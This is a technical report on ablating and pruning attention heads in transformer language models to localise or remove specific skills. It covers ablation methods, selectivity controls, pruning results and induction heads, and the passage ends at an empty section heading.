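# Pruning attention heads to remove specific skills in transformers

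## What an attention head is and what removing one means

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, and almost all of them use a design called the transformer. Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads, small units that work in parallel and carry information from earlier words to later ones. A model with 8 billion parameters may have about a thousand heads. Since 2019 researchers have been switching heads off to see what each one contributes. Most can be removed one at a time with little effect, but a few matter a great deal for a particular ability, such as arithmetic or copying from the prompt.

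That pattern suggests a way to remove a single ability from a model, which is to find the few heads it depends on and delete them. Whether this works depends on how much the deletion harms the model's other abilities. If it leaves the model unable to do much of anything, the model will also fail at addition, and an experimenter who tests only addition can't distinguish this general damage from the loss of one skill.

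### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each token position separately. Both parts compute something from the vector and add the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token.

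Feed-forward networks process each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention, and any skill that depends on earlier text has to use heads somewhere. A transformer keeps running with pieces missing because each piece's output is added to its input. Even when a layer has no heads left, its input still passes through the residual connection, as Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) note in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* about the translation models they pruned.

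### Inside one head

Each head has four weight matrices. For the token at position $i$, with residual vector $x_i$, three of them produce a query, a key and a value:

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The head takes the dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$. The softmax function turns those scores into positive weights that sum to one:

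$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key vector. The weights $A_{ij}$ make up the head's attention pattern, and they fix how much each token contributes. The head then averages the values using those weights, and the fourth matrix converts the average into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream:

$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad h(x)_i = W_O r_i$$

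In the text "Anna lent Piotr her car because he", if the query at "he" scores high against the key at "Piotr", most of the attention weight goes to "Piotr". The vector that the head adds at "he" then consists mainly of what $W_V$ and $W_O$ extract from "Piotr". $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which token the information comes from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these operations are separable. An experimenter can therefore disrupt one without changing the other. For example, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) includes tests that block only a particular attention pattern in the chosen heads, as well as tests that switch the same heads off entirely.

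### A layer as a sum of heads

Most code, like the original description of the transformer, joins the results of all $H$ heads in a layer end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. That hides a simple structure. Cut the large matrix into blocks, one per head, and the product becomes a sum:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} W_O^h r^h$$

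No term depends on any other term in the same layer. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, made use of this by attaching a mask $\xi_h$ to each head, with a value of either 0 or 1:

$$\text{layer output} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h \, W_O^h r^h$$

When every mask is 1, this is the original model. In a layer of four heads, setting $\xi_3 = 0$ removes the third head's term and leaves the other three unchanged, giving $W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + W_O^4 r^4$.

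The effect of removing a head can be calculated exactly only within its attention layer. The feed-forward network and all later layers then receive a residual stream without the head's vector, so their outputs change too. Some of these changes add to the damage, while others make up for part of the loss within the same run, an effect known as self-repair. The score after a removal therefore measures how the whole model performs without the head, and the change in score may be larger or smaller than the head's own contribution.

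Applying a mask to every layer in the same way gives a model with $L$ layers $L \times H$ switches. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in total, and Qwen 2.5 14B, from Alibaba, has 1,920 heads. Researchers usually label a head by layer and position, counting from zero, so L16H21 is head 21 of layer 16.

### Switching a head off and cutting it out

Head ablation, also called knockout, replaces a head's output with something uninformative while the model runs. Extra code makes the replacement and the weights don't change, so the next run can ablate a different head. Pruning permanently removes the head from the model.

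Without retraining, pruning a head gives the same outputs as the simplest kind of ablation. Replacing the head's output with zeros, zeroing its block of $W_O$ and deleting the block from the file all remove the same term from the sum. The methods differ in how fast the model runs. Michel and colleagues found that physically removing half the heads of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google, made it up to 17.5% faster on large batches of text, but barely faster on single examples. In *Magnitude Profile Pruning*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weights of half the heads without physically removing them. They measured anything from a small slowdown to a gain of about 3.5%, because standard software still multiplies by the zeros.

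If a model continues training while its heads are pruned, the remaining heads can adapt. Voita and colleagues started from a trained translation model, added an adjustable gate to each head of the encoder (the part that processes the source sentence), and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. They froze the decoder, which produces the translation, so that it could not take over the work of the pruned heads. This kind of experiment measures how few heads a model can manage with after adapting, while ablation measures what the model depends on as it stands. A skill that disappears under ablation might therefore survive pruning with training.

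Papers use "pruning" and "ablation" loosely. For example, *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) defines pruning a head as zeroing its output vector, which this report calls an ablation.

### What goes in the head's place

Every ablation of a single head $k$ replaces one term of the sum with a substitute vector $c$:

$$\text{layer output} = \sum_{h \neq k} W_O^h r^h + c$$

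Zero ablation sets $c = 0$. It is the only choice that corresponds directly to deleting the head, but it can overstate the head's importance. If a head adds nearly the same vector whatever the text, later layers will have adjusted to that vector during training, and removing it can disrupt them even though it carried almost no information about the input.

Mean ablation sets $c$ to the head's average output over a reference set of texts, which keeps the constant part of the output and removes the variation. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use it to avoid feeding the rest of the model vectors unlike any it normally receives, and report that their findings hold under other ablation methods. The choice of reference set matters because a head's average output over prompts for a single task can evidently carry information about that task.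 In the same paper, Yin and Steinhardt insert such an average into prompts with scrambled examples to see how far it restores the right answer. Using that average for an ablation might therefore leave in place what the ablation was meant to remove.

Resampling ablation sets $c$ to the same head's output on a different input, either a random one or a near copy with one detail changed, such as a swapped name. The substitute is a vector that the head actually produces, but it can carry wrong information. A drop in the score may therefore come from losing the head's contribution or from adding that wrong information.

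An ablation can also hold the other heads' attention patterns fixed. Ablating a head changes the residual stream, from which later heads compute their queries and keys, so those heads may attend to different tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, prevent this in some experiments with a "pattern-preserving ablation". They record all the attention patterns in a normal run, then ablate the head in a second run while forcing the model to use the recorded patterns. This isolates the information that the head passes on, but it misses heads that mainly affect where later heads attend, such as those in the first half of an induction mechanism. The choice among these methods can change which heads look important.

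### Heads that share keys and values

In the plain design every head has its own keys and values. Most large models now use grouped-query attention instead, according to *HydraHead* (2026). The reason is memory traffic. A model that generates text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens and loads them again for each new one, which Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, describe as a severe bottleneck. Their remedy was to divide the heads of a layer into groups. Heads in a group keep their own queries but share one set of keys and one set of values. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 32 heads of a layer fall into eight groups of four. *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* (2025) writes the arrangement as

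$$\text{head}_i = \mathrm{Attention}(Q_i, K_{g(i)}, V_{g(i)})$$

where $g(i)$ is the group that head $i$ belongs to.

Ablation works the same way when heads share keys. Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention pattern, as well as its own block of $W_O$, so masking a head still removes exactly one term from the layer's output. Cutting a head out of the weights is harder. *QK-Wanda* (2026) points out that deleting a single query weight affects one head, while deleting a single key weight affects every head that uses that key.

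Pruning methods handle shared keys and values in different ways. Dewage and colleagues zero a head's query and output weights and leave the shared keys and values alone until they have removed every head in the group. This keeps the removal precise but saves fewer parameters. Removing half the heads cuts about 8% of the parameters in grouped models, compared with as much as 16% in models of the older design, though part of that gap comes from the larger feed-forward networks in the newer models. *Prune, Update and Trim* (Coello de Portugal Mecke, Hanika and Schmidt-Thieme, 2026) deletes a key-value head together with all its query heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, this means removing at least four heads at a time, even if only one of them serves the unwanted skill.

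How much this matters in practice is uncertain. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied six models that use grouped-query attention and found that heads for the same task are sometimes in the same group. They suggest that such heads may draw on shared keys and values in parallel. Where that holds, removing the whole group would harm other skills less than one might fear.

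### Skills and learning from the prompt

A skill, such as adding two numbers, is something a model can do across many inputs, unlike a single stored fact such as the capital of Peru. Bair and colleagues similarly count as capabilities only behaviours that do not rest solely on factual knowledge or memorisation. In practice, researchers measure a skill by a score on a set of test questions, so a head that affects the score may matter for the format of the questions and have little to do with the skill. Testing the same heads on a second dataset for the same skill, as Bair and colleagues do for mathematics and for code, partly guards against this error.

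In-context learning, which researchers measure in two ways, means getting better at a task from material in the prompt, with no change to the weights. The familiar form is few-shot prompting. For example, a model that continues the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:" with "late" has picked up the task from two examples. Few-shot accuracy is the share of correct continuations. Yin and Steinhardt give the model ten such pairs and then one new input to complete.

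Olsson and colleagues use a broader measure that needs no particular task. They compare how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, reasoning that a model that learns from context should do better later in the text. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy, since an ablation can lower one and barely change the other.

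### Testing whether a removal is selective

For a model $M$ and a set of heads $S$, the drop on a task $T$ is the accuracy of the intact model minus its accuracy with the heads off:

$$\Delta_T(S) = \mathrm{Acc}_T(M) - \mathrm{Acc}_T(M \setminus S)$$

A large drop on the target task shows only that the model needed the removed heads for that task, and it would need many of its heads for any task. The test therefore also has to measure the drop on unrelated tasks. For this, Bair and colleagues average results on four general benchmarks, which cover common sense, reading comprehension, science questions and general knowledge.

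Both drops must then be compared with a random-head control, which applies the same ablation to an equal number of randomly chosen heads. Without it, a researcher cannot tell whether a drop comes from losing these particular heads or from losing that many heads. Some studies also limit which heads can be chosen at random. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) excludes any head that carried even a moderate amount of the information under study, which keeps weaker versions of the target heads out of the control group.

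Researchers should average over several random controls, particularly when the set of removed heads is large, because a single control can look terrible or harmless depending on which heads are drawn. Bair and colleagues list three universal heads in Llama 3.1 8B, heads whose removal harms many unrelated tasks. Five heads picked at random from that model's 1,024 will include at least one of the three about 1.5% of the time. A random fifth of the model's heads will include at least one about half the time.

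The following numbers are invented. A model answers 80% of arithmetic questions correctly and averages 70% on a set of unrelated tests. A researcher has two candidate sets of five heads, A and B, and ablates each in turn.

| Invented example | Arithmetic | Unrelated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80% | 70% |
| Five random heads off (average of several draws) | 78% | 69% |
| Set A off | 40% | 68% |
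| Set B off | 40% | 42% |

Removing either set lowers the arithmetic score by 40 points, 38 more than removing random heads does, so arithmetic alone doesn't distinguish the two sets. On the unrelated tests, removing set A lowers scores by one point more than removing random heads, and removing set B lowers them by 27 points more. Removing A is therefore selective, or nearly so, while removing B does general damage that includes arithmetic. If removing random heads had also brought arithmetic down to 40%, the results would not have shown anything special about the heads in either set.

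### Scores near chance

Set B is in fact worse than the table suggests. Arithmetic questions that ask for a number have a floor close to zero, since a guess is almost never right. Multiple-choice tests have a much higher one: a model that guesses gets 25% on four options and 50% on two. Suppose guessing scores 30% on the invented unrelated tests. The intact model then had 40 points to lose there, and set B took 28 of them. A fairer measure divides the drop by the room available:

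$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathrm{Acc}(M \setminus S)}{\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \text{chance}}$$

By this measure, removing set B reduced the model's general ability by 70% and its arithmetic ability by only 50%, although arithmetic fell by more raw points.

Once a score falls to its floor, it cannot show further damage from pruning. Dewage and colleagues pruned half the heads of a language model with several methods and tested it on three tasks. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, every method they report scored 47.3%, about what guessing would give. Differences between the methods were still visible on the other tasks. In recognising paraphrases, for example, one method kept an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 81.4, while most of the others scored far lower. They may be right to conclude that the first task cannot tolerate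 the loss of half the heads, but its scores cannot show whether some methods did far more harm than others.

An ablation can also look more selective than it is if the intact model scores near chance on the unrelated tests. A weak model that scores 28% on four-option questions can lose only three points before it reaches chance, so even an ablation that badly damages the model will produce a small drop on unrelated tasks beside a large one on the target. The unrelated tests therefore need to be ones the intact model does well on.

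## Pruning experiments: how many heads a model can lose

In the earliest pruning experiments, researchers removed as many heads as they could from a model that did a single task, such as translation, and tracked its score on that task. They were not trying to remove a specific skill. Two groups published results of this kind in 2019 and differed widely on how many heads could be removed.

### Removing heads from a finished model

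Michel and colleagues pruned heads from two trained models without adjusting the remaining weights. The first model translated English into French and had three kinds of heads, with 96 of each kind in six layers of 16. Encoder heads move information between words of the source, decoder heads move it between words of the translation, and encoder-decoder heads move it from the source to the translation. The second model was a copy of BERT with 144 heads, further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

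They scored the translations with BLEU, an automatic measure that runs from 0 to 100. It counts how many short word sequences in the machine's translation also occur in a human translation of the same text, and penalises output that is too short. The intact model scored 36.05.

Switching off the encoder heads one at a time made little difference. Only 8 of the 96 removals changed the BLEU score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those raised it. The largest loss from removing a single head was 0.53 points.

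The next experiment reduced one layer at a time to its single best head. Most layers lost little, but in the last encoder-decoder layer the score fell by 13.56 points, more than a third of the total. Choosing the best head on the same sentences used for the final score makes the result look better than it is, so the test was repeated with the head chosen on separate data. One head was then enough, without a significant loss, in half of the translation model's layers and in all of BERT's, but the loss in the last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89 points.

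### Ranking heads by gradient

Removing a single head reveals little about the effect of removing many at once, because one head can compensate for the loss of another that does similar work. There are also far too many combinations to test. Michel and colleagues therefore ranked all the heads and removed them starting with the lowest-ranked.

Their ranking uses the masks $\xi_h$ that multiply each head's output. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the right output for an input $x$. Its derivative with respect to a mask estimates how fast the loss would change if someone turned that head down a little. The importance score averages the size of this derivative over many inputs:

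$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right| = \mathbb{E}_x \left| o_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial o_h(x)} \right|$$

Here $o_h(x)$ is the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream, and the second form follows from the chain rule. A head scores high if its output is large and lies in a direction to which the loss is sensitive. Without the absolute value, a head would score zero if turning it down raised the loss by 0.2 on one sentence and lowered it by 0.2 on the next, although the model's output depends on the head both times. One forward and one backward pass per input give the scores of all the heads at once.

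The score extrapolates linearly from the slope at $\xi_h = 1$ down to 0. Pruning in order of $I_h$ still preserved quality for longer than pruning in order of the directly measured single-head losses, perhaps because most of those losses were too small to tell from noise.

Michel and colleagues removed a tenth of the heads at each step, and could remove about 20% from the translation model and 40% from BERT before the score fell sharply. Copies of BERT trained for other tasks could lose up to 50% (judging grammaticality, recognising paraphrases) or 60% (classifying the sentiment of film reviews). In the translation model, the limit depended on the kind of head. BLEU stayed around 30 with only a fifth of either the encoder heads or the decoder heads left, but removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads ruined the translations.

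They also repeated the pruning at successive stages of training, using a smaller German-to-English model. After one or two passes through the training data, the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, as if all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth pass onward, they could remove up to 40% of the heads while keeping 85 to 90% of the score. Training therefore produces the division into important and spare heads.

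### Pruning with gates

Voita and colleagues continued training their model while a penalty shut the gates on its encoder heads. Each gate $g_h$ multiplies the output of head $h$, and the training objective combines the penalty with the ordinary translation loss:

$$\text{objective} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

Ideally the penalty would be the number of open gates, but that number changes in whole steps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Voita and colleagues instead made each gate a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a distribution that places some probability on exactly 0 and some on exactly 1. Training adjusts the distributions, and the penalty is the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes open gates more heavily, so fewer heads survive. By the end of training, almost every gate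 was either nearly certain to be open or nearly certain to be shut, so the final model could keep some heads and drop the others.

Their English-to-Russian model had 48 encoder heads. On WMT, a standard collection of translation data, pruning 38 of them lowered BLEU by 0.15. On film subtitles, where sentences are short, pruning 44 lowered it by 0.25.

Before pruning, they had sorted the heads by what they attended to. A positional head puts its largest weight on a neighbouring word at least 90% of the time. A syntactic head identifies a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its object, clearly more often than a rule that always picks the most common relative position. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. With 17 heads left, the subtitles model still had heads of all these types, and the positional and syntactic heads were the last to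 be pruned.

This evidence that particular heads hold particular skills is weaker than it looks, because the surviving heads may not have had the same roles in the original model. As the number of heads shrank, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well.

Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, found a similar problem when they applied the gate method to a model that summarises news articles. Pruning 34 of its 64 heads caused almost no change in ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a human summary (38.67 against 38.76). All the positional heads survived and made up almost half of those that remained. The model also had a decoder head that concentrated on place names, which seems useful for summarising news. Yet switching off that head made no significant difference. When heads were switched off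 one at a time, the only one that did make a significant difference was a head specially trained to copy words from the article. A second model, identical except for its random starting weights, had no place-name head.

### Why the two totals differ

Voita and colleagues pruned 38 of 48 heads, or 79%, compared with Michel's 20%. Part of the gap arises because the 79% counts only encoder heads, which were pruned first when Voita and colleagues put gates on all three kinds of attention. In that experiment, the WMT model kept 58 of its 144 heads and lost 0.24 BLEU. The 60% of heads it lost is still three times Michel's share.

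Most of the rest comes from retraining. In a rough comparison, with about a fifth of the encoder heads left, Michel's model lost about six BLEU points and Voita's lost 0.15. The models differ in size and language pair, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The weights of Voita's model, unlike those of Michel's, could adapt as heads were removed.

The extra heads are still useful during training. Voita and colleagues trained new models from scratch with the same few heads that pruning had left, and these models did worse than the pruned ones. With 26 heads, the pruned model scored 28.90 and the model trained from scratch scored 28.41, compared with 29.6 for the full model.

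More recent work on BERT found similar results. Livertovsky, Somin and Singer (2026), in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*, grouped heads with similar attention patterns, kept one from each group, and then fine-tuned the pruned model. On a five-way sentiment test, the score of a 144-head BERT fell from 53.6% to 51.0% when it kept 18% of its heads, and the score of a 384-head version fell from 56.8% to 53.3% when it kept 15%. Two other methods, which did not fine-tune after pruning, dropped to about 38% and 31%. They also chose different heads, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

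In one representative run, Livertovsky and colleagues compared the heads their method kept with those kept by its strongest rival, which trains gates and weights together. Each method kept 26 of the 144 heads, and 11 were the same, compared with about five expected by chance. With milder pruning, each kept 69 and 36 were the same, compared with 33 expected by chance. Yet across runs, the two methods' average accuracies were within three points of each other at both settings. A retrained model can evidently work with any of several quite different sets of heads, so the surviving heads do not show where a skill was located before pruning.

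### Seventy per cent of a large language model

The models in these studies were small, and each did one job. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) pruned heads from OPT-66B, a Meta language model with 66 billion parameters and 4,608 heads. They tested it on 14 tasks, mostly question answering, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt. Testing each head separately on every task would have taken too long, so they ranked the heads for each task by the gradient score. They then removed heads a tenth at a time, lowest-ranked first, without retraining the model.

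Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads, or some 15.7 billion parameters, had been removed. Far fewer of the feed-forward networks could be removed, only about 20% when the prompt had no examples and 10% when it had some. Removing 70% of the heads together with 20% of the feed-forward networks lowered accuracy by five percentage points when the prompt had no examples.

Neither group retrained its models, so size may be one reason OPT-66B could lose so much more than Michel's models. *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that structured pruning, which removes whole units of a network, hurt larger Qwen3 models less. At 20% pruning, the 32-billion-parameter model lost about one point of average accuracy and the 4-billion-parameter model lost 2.4 points. At 50%, the larger model still averaged 66.5% and the smaller one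 47.6%. These figures are only indirect evidence about pruning heads.

The tests may be another reason. At least half of Bansal's 14 tasks are two-way choices, where guessing scores about 50%. A translation model has to produce every word, so small faults have more chances to affect the result.

### Pruning newer models to save computing

The more recent studies mostly aim to reduce the compute a model needs, with the constraint that it keeps its skills. They differ mainly in how they choose the heads to remove, and that choice matters more than the number removed.

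Dewage and colleagues compared several ways of choosing on OPT-6.7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, removing 12.5%, 25% and 50% of the heads without retraining. They measured perplexity, which expresses how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The best result at each level was:

| Perplexity after pruning | 12.5% of heads removed | 25% removed | 50% removed |
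|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 18.5 | 27.9 | 152.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1 | 17.7 | 47.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.3 | 13.3 | 54.1 |

None of these models still works well after losing half its heads. The figures also leave out the huge differences between pruning methods. At the mildest level, which removes one head in eight, a gradient score gave the 11.1 on Llama 3 8B, whereas a score based on weights and activations gave 1,608, which means the model was broken.

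Dewage's own method needs no test data. It measures the size of each row of a head's weights and keeps the heads whose rows exceed the layer's average by more than two standard deviations. With half the heads removed from Llama 3 8B, this gave a perplexity of 7,227, and raising the threshold to 2.5 standard deviations lowered it to 283. Oddly, pruning Mistral by gradient score gave a perplexity of 93.6 after removing 12.5% of heads but 13.3 after removing 25%. Either the second batch of removals repaired damage from the first or the measurements are unstable, and it is hard to tell which from a single random seed.

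A few indispensable heads could produce spreads like these. In *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, removing one head in the first layer cut math accuracy to near zero, while removing certain other heads raised some scores.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, looked for spare heads by their behaviour. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head that finds nothing relevant still has to put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on the marker that opens every text, which carries no meaning of its own. The score for a head is its average weight on that first position:

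$$S_h = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^h_{t,0}$$

where $T$ is the length of the text. Sok and colleagues switched off heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B and tested each on MMLU, a large exam of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Heads with high scores made almost no difference. Among the rest the effects varied, and some removals hurt.

They then pruned by this score, leaving the first and last layers alone. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B. At 25%, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, while two methods based on the size of weights and activations left it at 40.3% and 57.2%.

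High scores were concentrated in the deeper layers, which fits the method in *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (2025). That method removes the query and key weights of heads in the upper layers without any training, then rescales the attention part of those layers so that the vectors in the residual stream keep their usual magnitude. But in Llama 3.1 some early heads also had high scores, and removing them sometimes lowered accuracy.

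A head's importance can also change as others are removed, so a ranking made once can become outdated. Coello de Portugal Mecke and colleagues therefore remeasure perplexity after each batch of removals. Bansal and colleagues ranked the heads only once, and they acknowledge that their simple procedure was not designed to find the best pruning. More careful selection might have let them remove more than 70%.

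### How many heads the data require

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, studied spare heads in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each input is a sequence of tokens in which one token carries a signal and the rest are noise. The signal is a mixture of $F$ hidden directions, and the mixture changes from one sequence to the next. The model has a single layer of $H$ heads and must return the token with the signal. Each head compares every token with one learned vector $k_h$, and the output is the plain average over heads:

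$$\hat{y}(X) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{softmax}(X k_h)^\top X$$

Here $X$ is the matrix of token vectors. If the signal has a non-zero average, all the heads first align with that average. Later they separate and learn the other directions one at a time, strongest first. Similarly, the heads in Michel's translation model were about equally important early in training and clearly divided by importance later.

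Sagitova and colleagues then pruned the trained heads one by one, rescaling the output each time. With $H$ heads and $F$ hidden directions, they could remove about $H - F$ heads without a significant loss, leaving about one head for each direction. For eight heads and four directions, that is about four heads. This result comes from numerical experiments, not a proof.

With ordinary softmax, heads learned mixtures of several directions, so the count does not mean that each surviving head handles one. Heads were more specialised in variants of attention that let a head contribute almost nothing when no token matches it. With these variants, the error rose more steeply than with ordinary softmax once pruning went past the $H - F$ limit.

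The paper acknowledges that its setup, with one layer, no residual connection and a stylised task, is far from a language model. Nobody knows what $F$ would be for English text. If the principle carries over, the number of spare heads depends on the test as well as the model. A narrow test involves few patterns, so it would make many heads look unnecessary.

### What an average score hides

An average drop of 0.15 BLEU could mean that every translation got very slightly worse, or that the model now fails completely on a construction that occurs in one sentence out of several hundred.

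Scores on separate benchmarks show how uneven the damage can be. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama 3.1 8B at 25%, the average fell by 4.2 points, which seems mild. The last column below gives the share lost after allowing for guessing:

| Benchmark | Intact | Pruned | Score from guessing | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 65.3% | 52.4% | 25% | 32% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 33.6% | 31.6% | 25% | 23% |
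| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 78.1% | 72.2% | 50% | 21% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 82.9% | 78.7% | 50% | 13% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 55.0% | 52.1% | 25% | 10% |
| HellaSwag (likely continuations) | 61.8% | 58.9% | 25% | 8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical sense) | 79.1% | 77.8% | 50% | 4% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science) | 82.2% | 81.0% | 25% | 2% |

The model lost about a third of its performance on MMLU and almost none on the easier science questions. Sok and colleagues had also used MMLU to compute the scores for choosing what to prune. The OpenBookQA figure is weak evidence because the intact model scored barely above guessing.

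Perplexity is also an unreliable summary of a pruned model's abilities. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the rival methods gave a better perplexity than Sok's method (10.8 against 20.6) but a much lower MMLU score (34.4% against 52.4%). In Dewage's results for RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, with half its heads removed, the method that preserved paraphrase recognition and one that destroyed it gave similar perplexities, 42.2 and 45.8.

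A head that is unnecessary for one task can also be necessary for another. Bansal and colleagues tested this by pruning OPT-66B with a head ranking computed for ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension task, then testing the model on COPA (choosing a plausible cause or effect) and Winogrande. Removing up to half of the heads had little effect on either task. Removing 70% sharply reduced accuracy on both, although the model could lose about that many heads on each task when the ranking was computed for that task.

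The rankings were fairly similar at the top. The most important 30% of heads for ReCoRD included 71% of the most important 30% for COPA. The other 29%, about 400 heads, had looked dispensable for reading comprehension. A ranking averaged over all 14 tasks transferred well to a set of mathematics questions that were not used to compute it, and less well to LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The sharp fall on COPA and Winogrande also depended on the prompt. It appeared when the model had no worked examples, became milder with one, and disappeared with five.

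## Ablating induction heads to impair copying and learning from the prompt

Pruning experiments start with the whole model and remove the parts it doesn't need. Other studies start with a single mechanism, induction, which is better understood than most. Researchers disable the heads that carry it out and measure what the model can no longer do.

Induction continues repeated sequences. If the current token has already appeared in the text, induction raises the probability of the token that followed it last time. Elhage and colleagues described induction in 2021, in two-layer models without feed-forward networks.

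### Induction on a four-token text

Suppose the text so far is "Ada Byron met Ada" and each word is one token. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Byron":

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "Byron" now carries a mark for "Ada", the vector at "met" carries a mark for "Byron", and the vector at the second "Ada" carries a mark for "met".
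2. In a later layer, the induction head forms its query at the last token from "Ada" itself, and forms its keys from the marks. The best match is at "Byron", because the mark there is "Ada".
3. Most of the attention weight therefore goes to "Byron", and the head copies the identity of "Byron" into the residual stream at the last position.
4. When the model converts the final vector into scores, the score for "Byron" is higher than it would otherwise have been.

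The induction head has to find a token by what came before it. A head in the first layer can't do this, because its key at "Byron" depends only on "Byron". Olsson and colleagues checked this reasoning by letting each head mix the key of each token with the key of the token before it, in a learned proportion. Ordinary one-layer models never develop induction heads or get much better at predicting later tokens, but one-layer models with mixed keys did get better at predicting them.

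Not all models use this route. Olsson and colleagues found signs of a second route in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. In this route, the earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes its position to the induction head, which attends to the token after that copy.

The four-step account covers most of what these heads do in very small models. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research described replacing both heads' attention scores with idealised ones. Perfect attention to the previous token reversed 99% of the increase in loss that ablating the previous-token head caused. For the induction head, a simple rule that attended to exact matches and to the first token reversed about 65% of the increase, and adding matches on two tokens in a row reversed another 10%.

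Induction can also cause errors. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after induction heads formed. Afterward, the model was better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared several times, but worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

### The prefix-matching score

Researchers find induction heads by their behaviour on text that has no meaning. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens followed by the same sequence again, so that nothing learned in training helps with the prediction and only the repetition does. The prefix-matching score of a head is the average attention weight it puts on the token that induction should select. For a sequence of length $N$ that appears twice, the definition in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) amounts to

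$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1} a_{N+j,\;j+1}$$

where $a_{s,t}$ is the attention weight from position $s$ to position $t$. The second copy of token $j$ is at position $N+j$, and the token that followed its first copy is at $j+1$. With five letters, A B C D E A B C D E, the second A is at position 6 and the right target is position 2, the first B. A head that always attends to the right token scores 1. With sequences of 1,000 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores below 0.001.

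*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by Joy Crosbie and Ekaterina Shutova, scores attention heads on five sequences, each made of 50 random tokens repeated four times, and averages the results. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest scored 0.98.

The prefix-matching score does not test whether a head raises the logit of the token it attends to, which Olsson and colleagues also require of an induction head. Crosbie and Shutova leave out this copying test because Bansal and colleagues had found that many less relevant heads also pass it. However, in models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that match prefixes well but lower the logit of the token they attend to. Ranking heads by prefix matching alone could select these heads for removal, which might strengthen copying.

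### Ablations in small models

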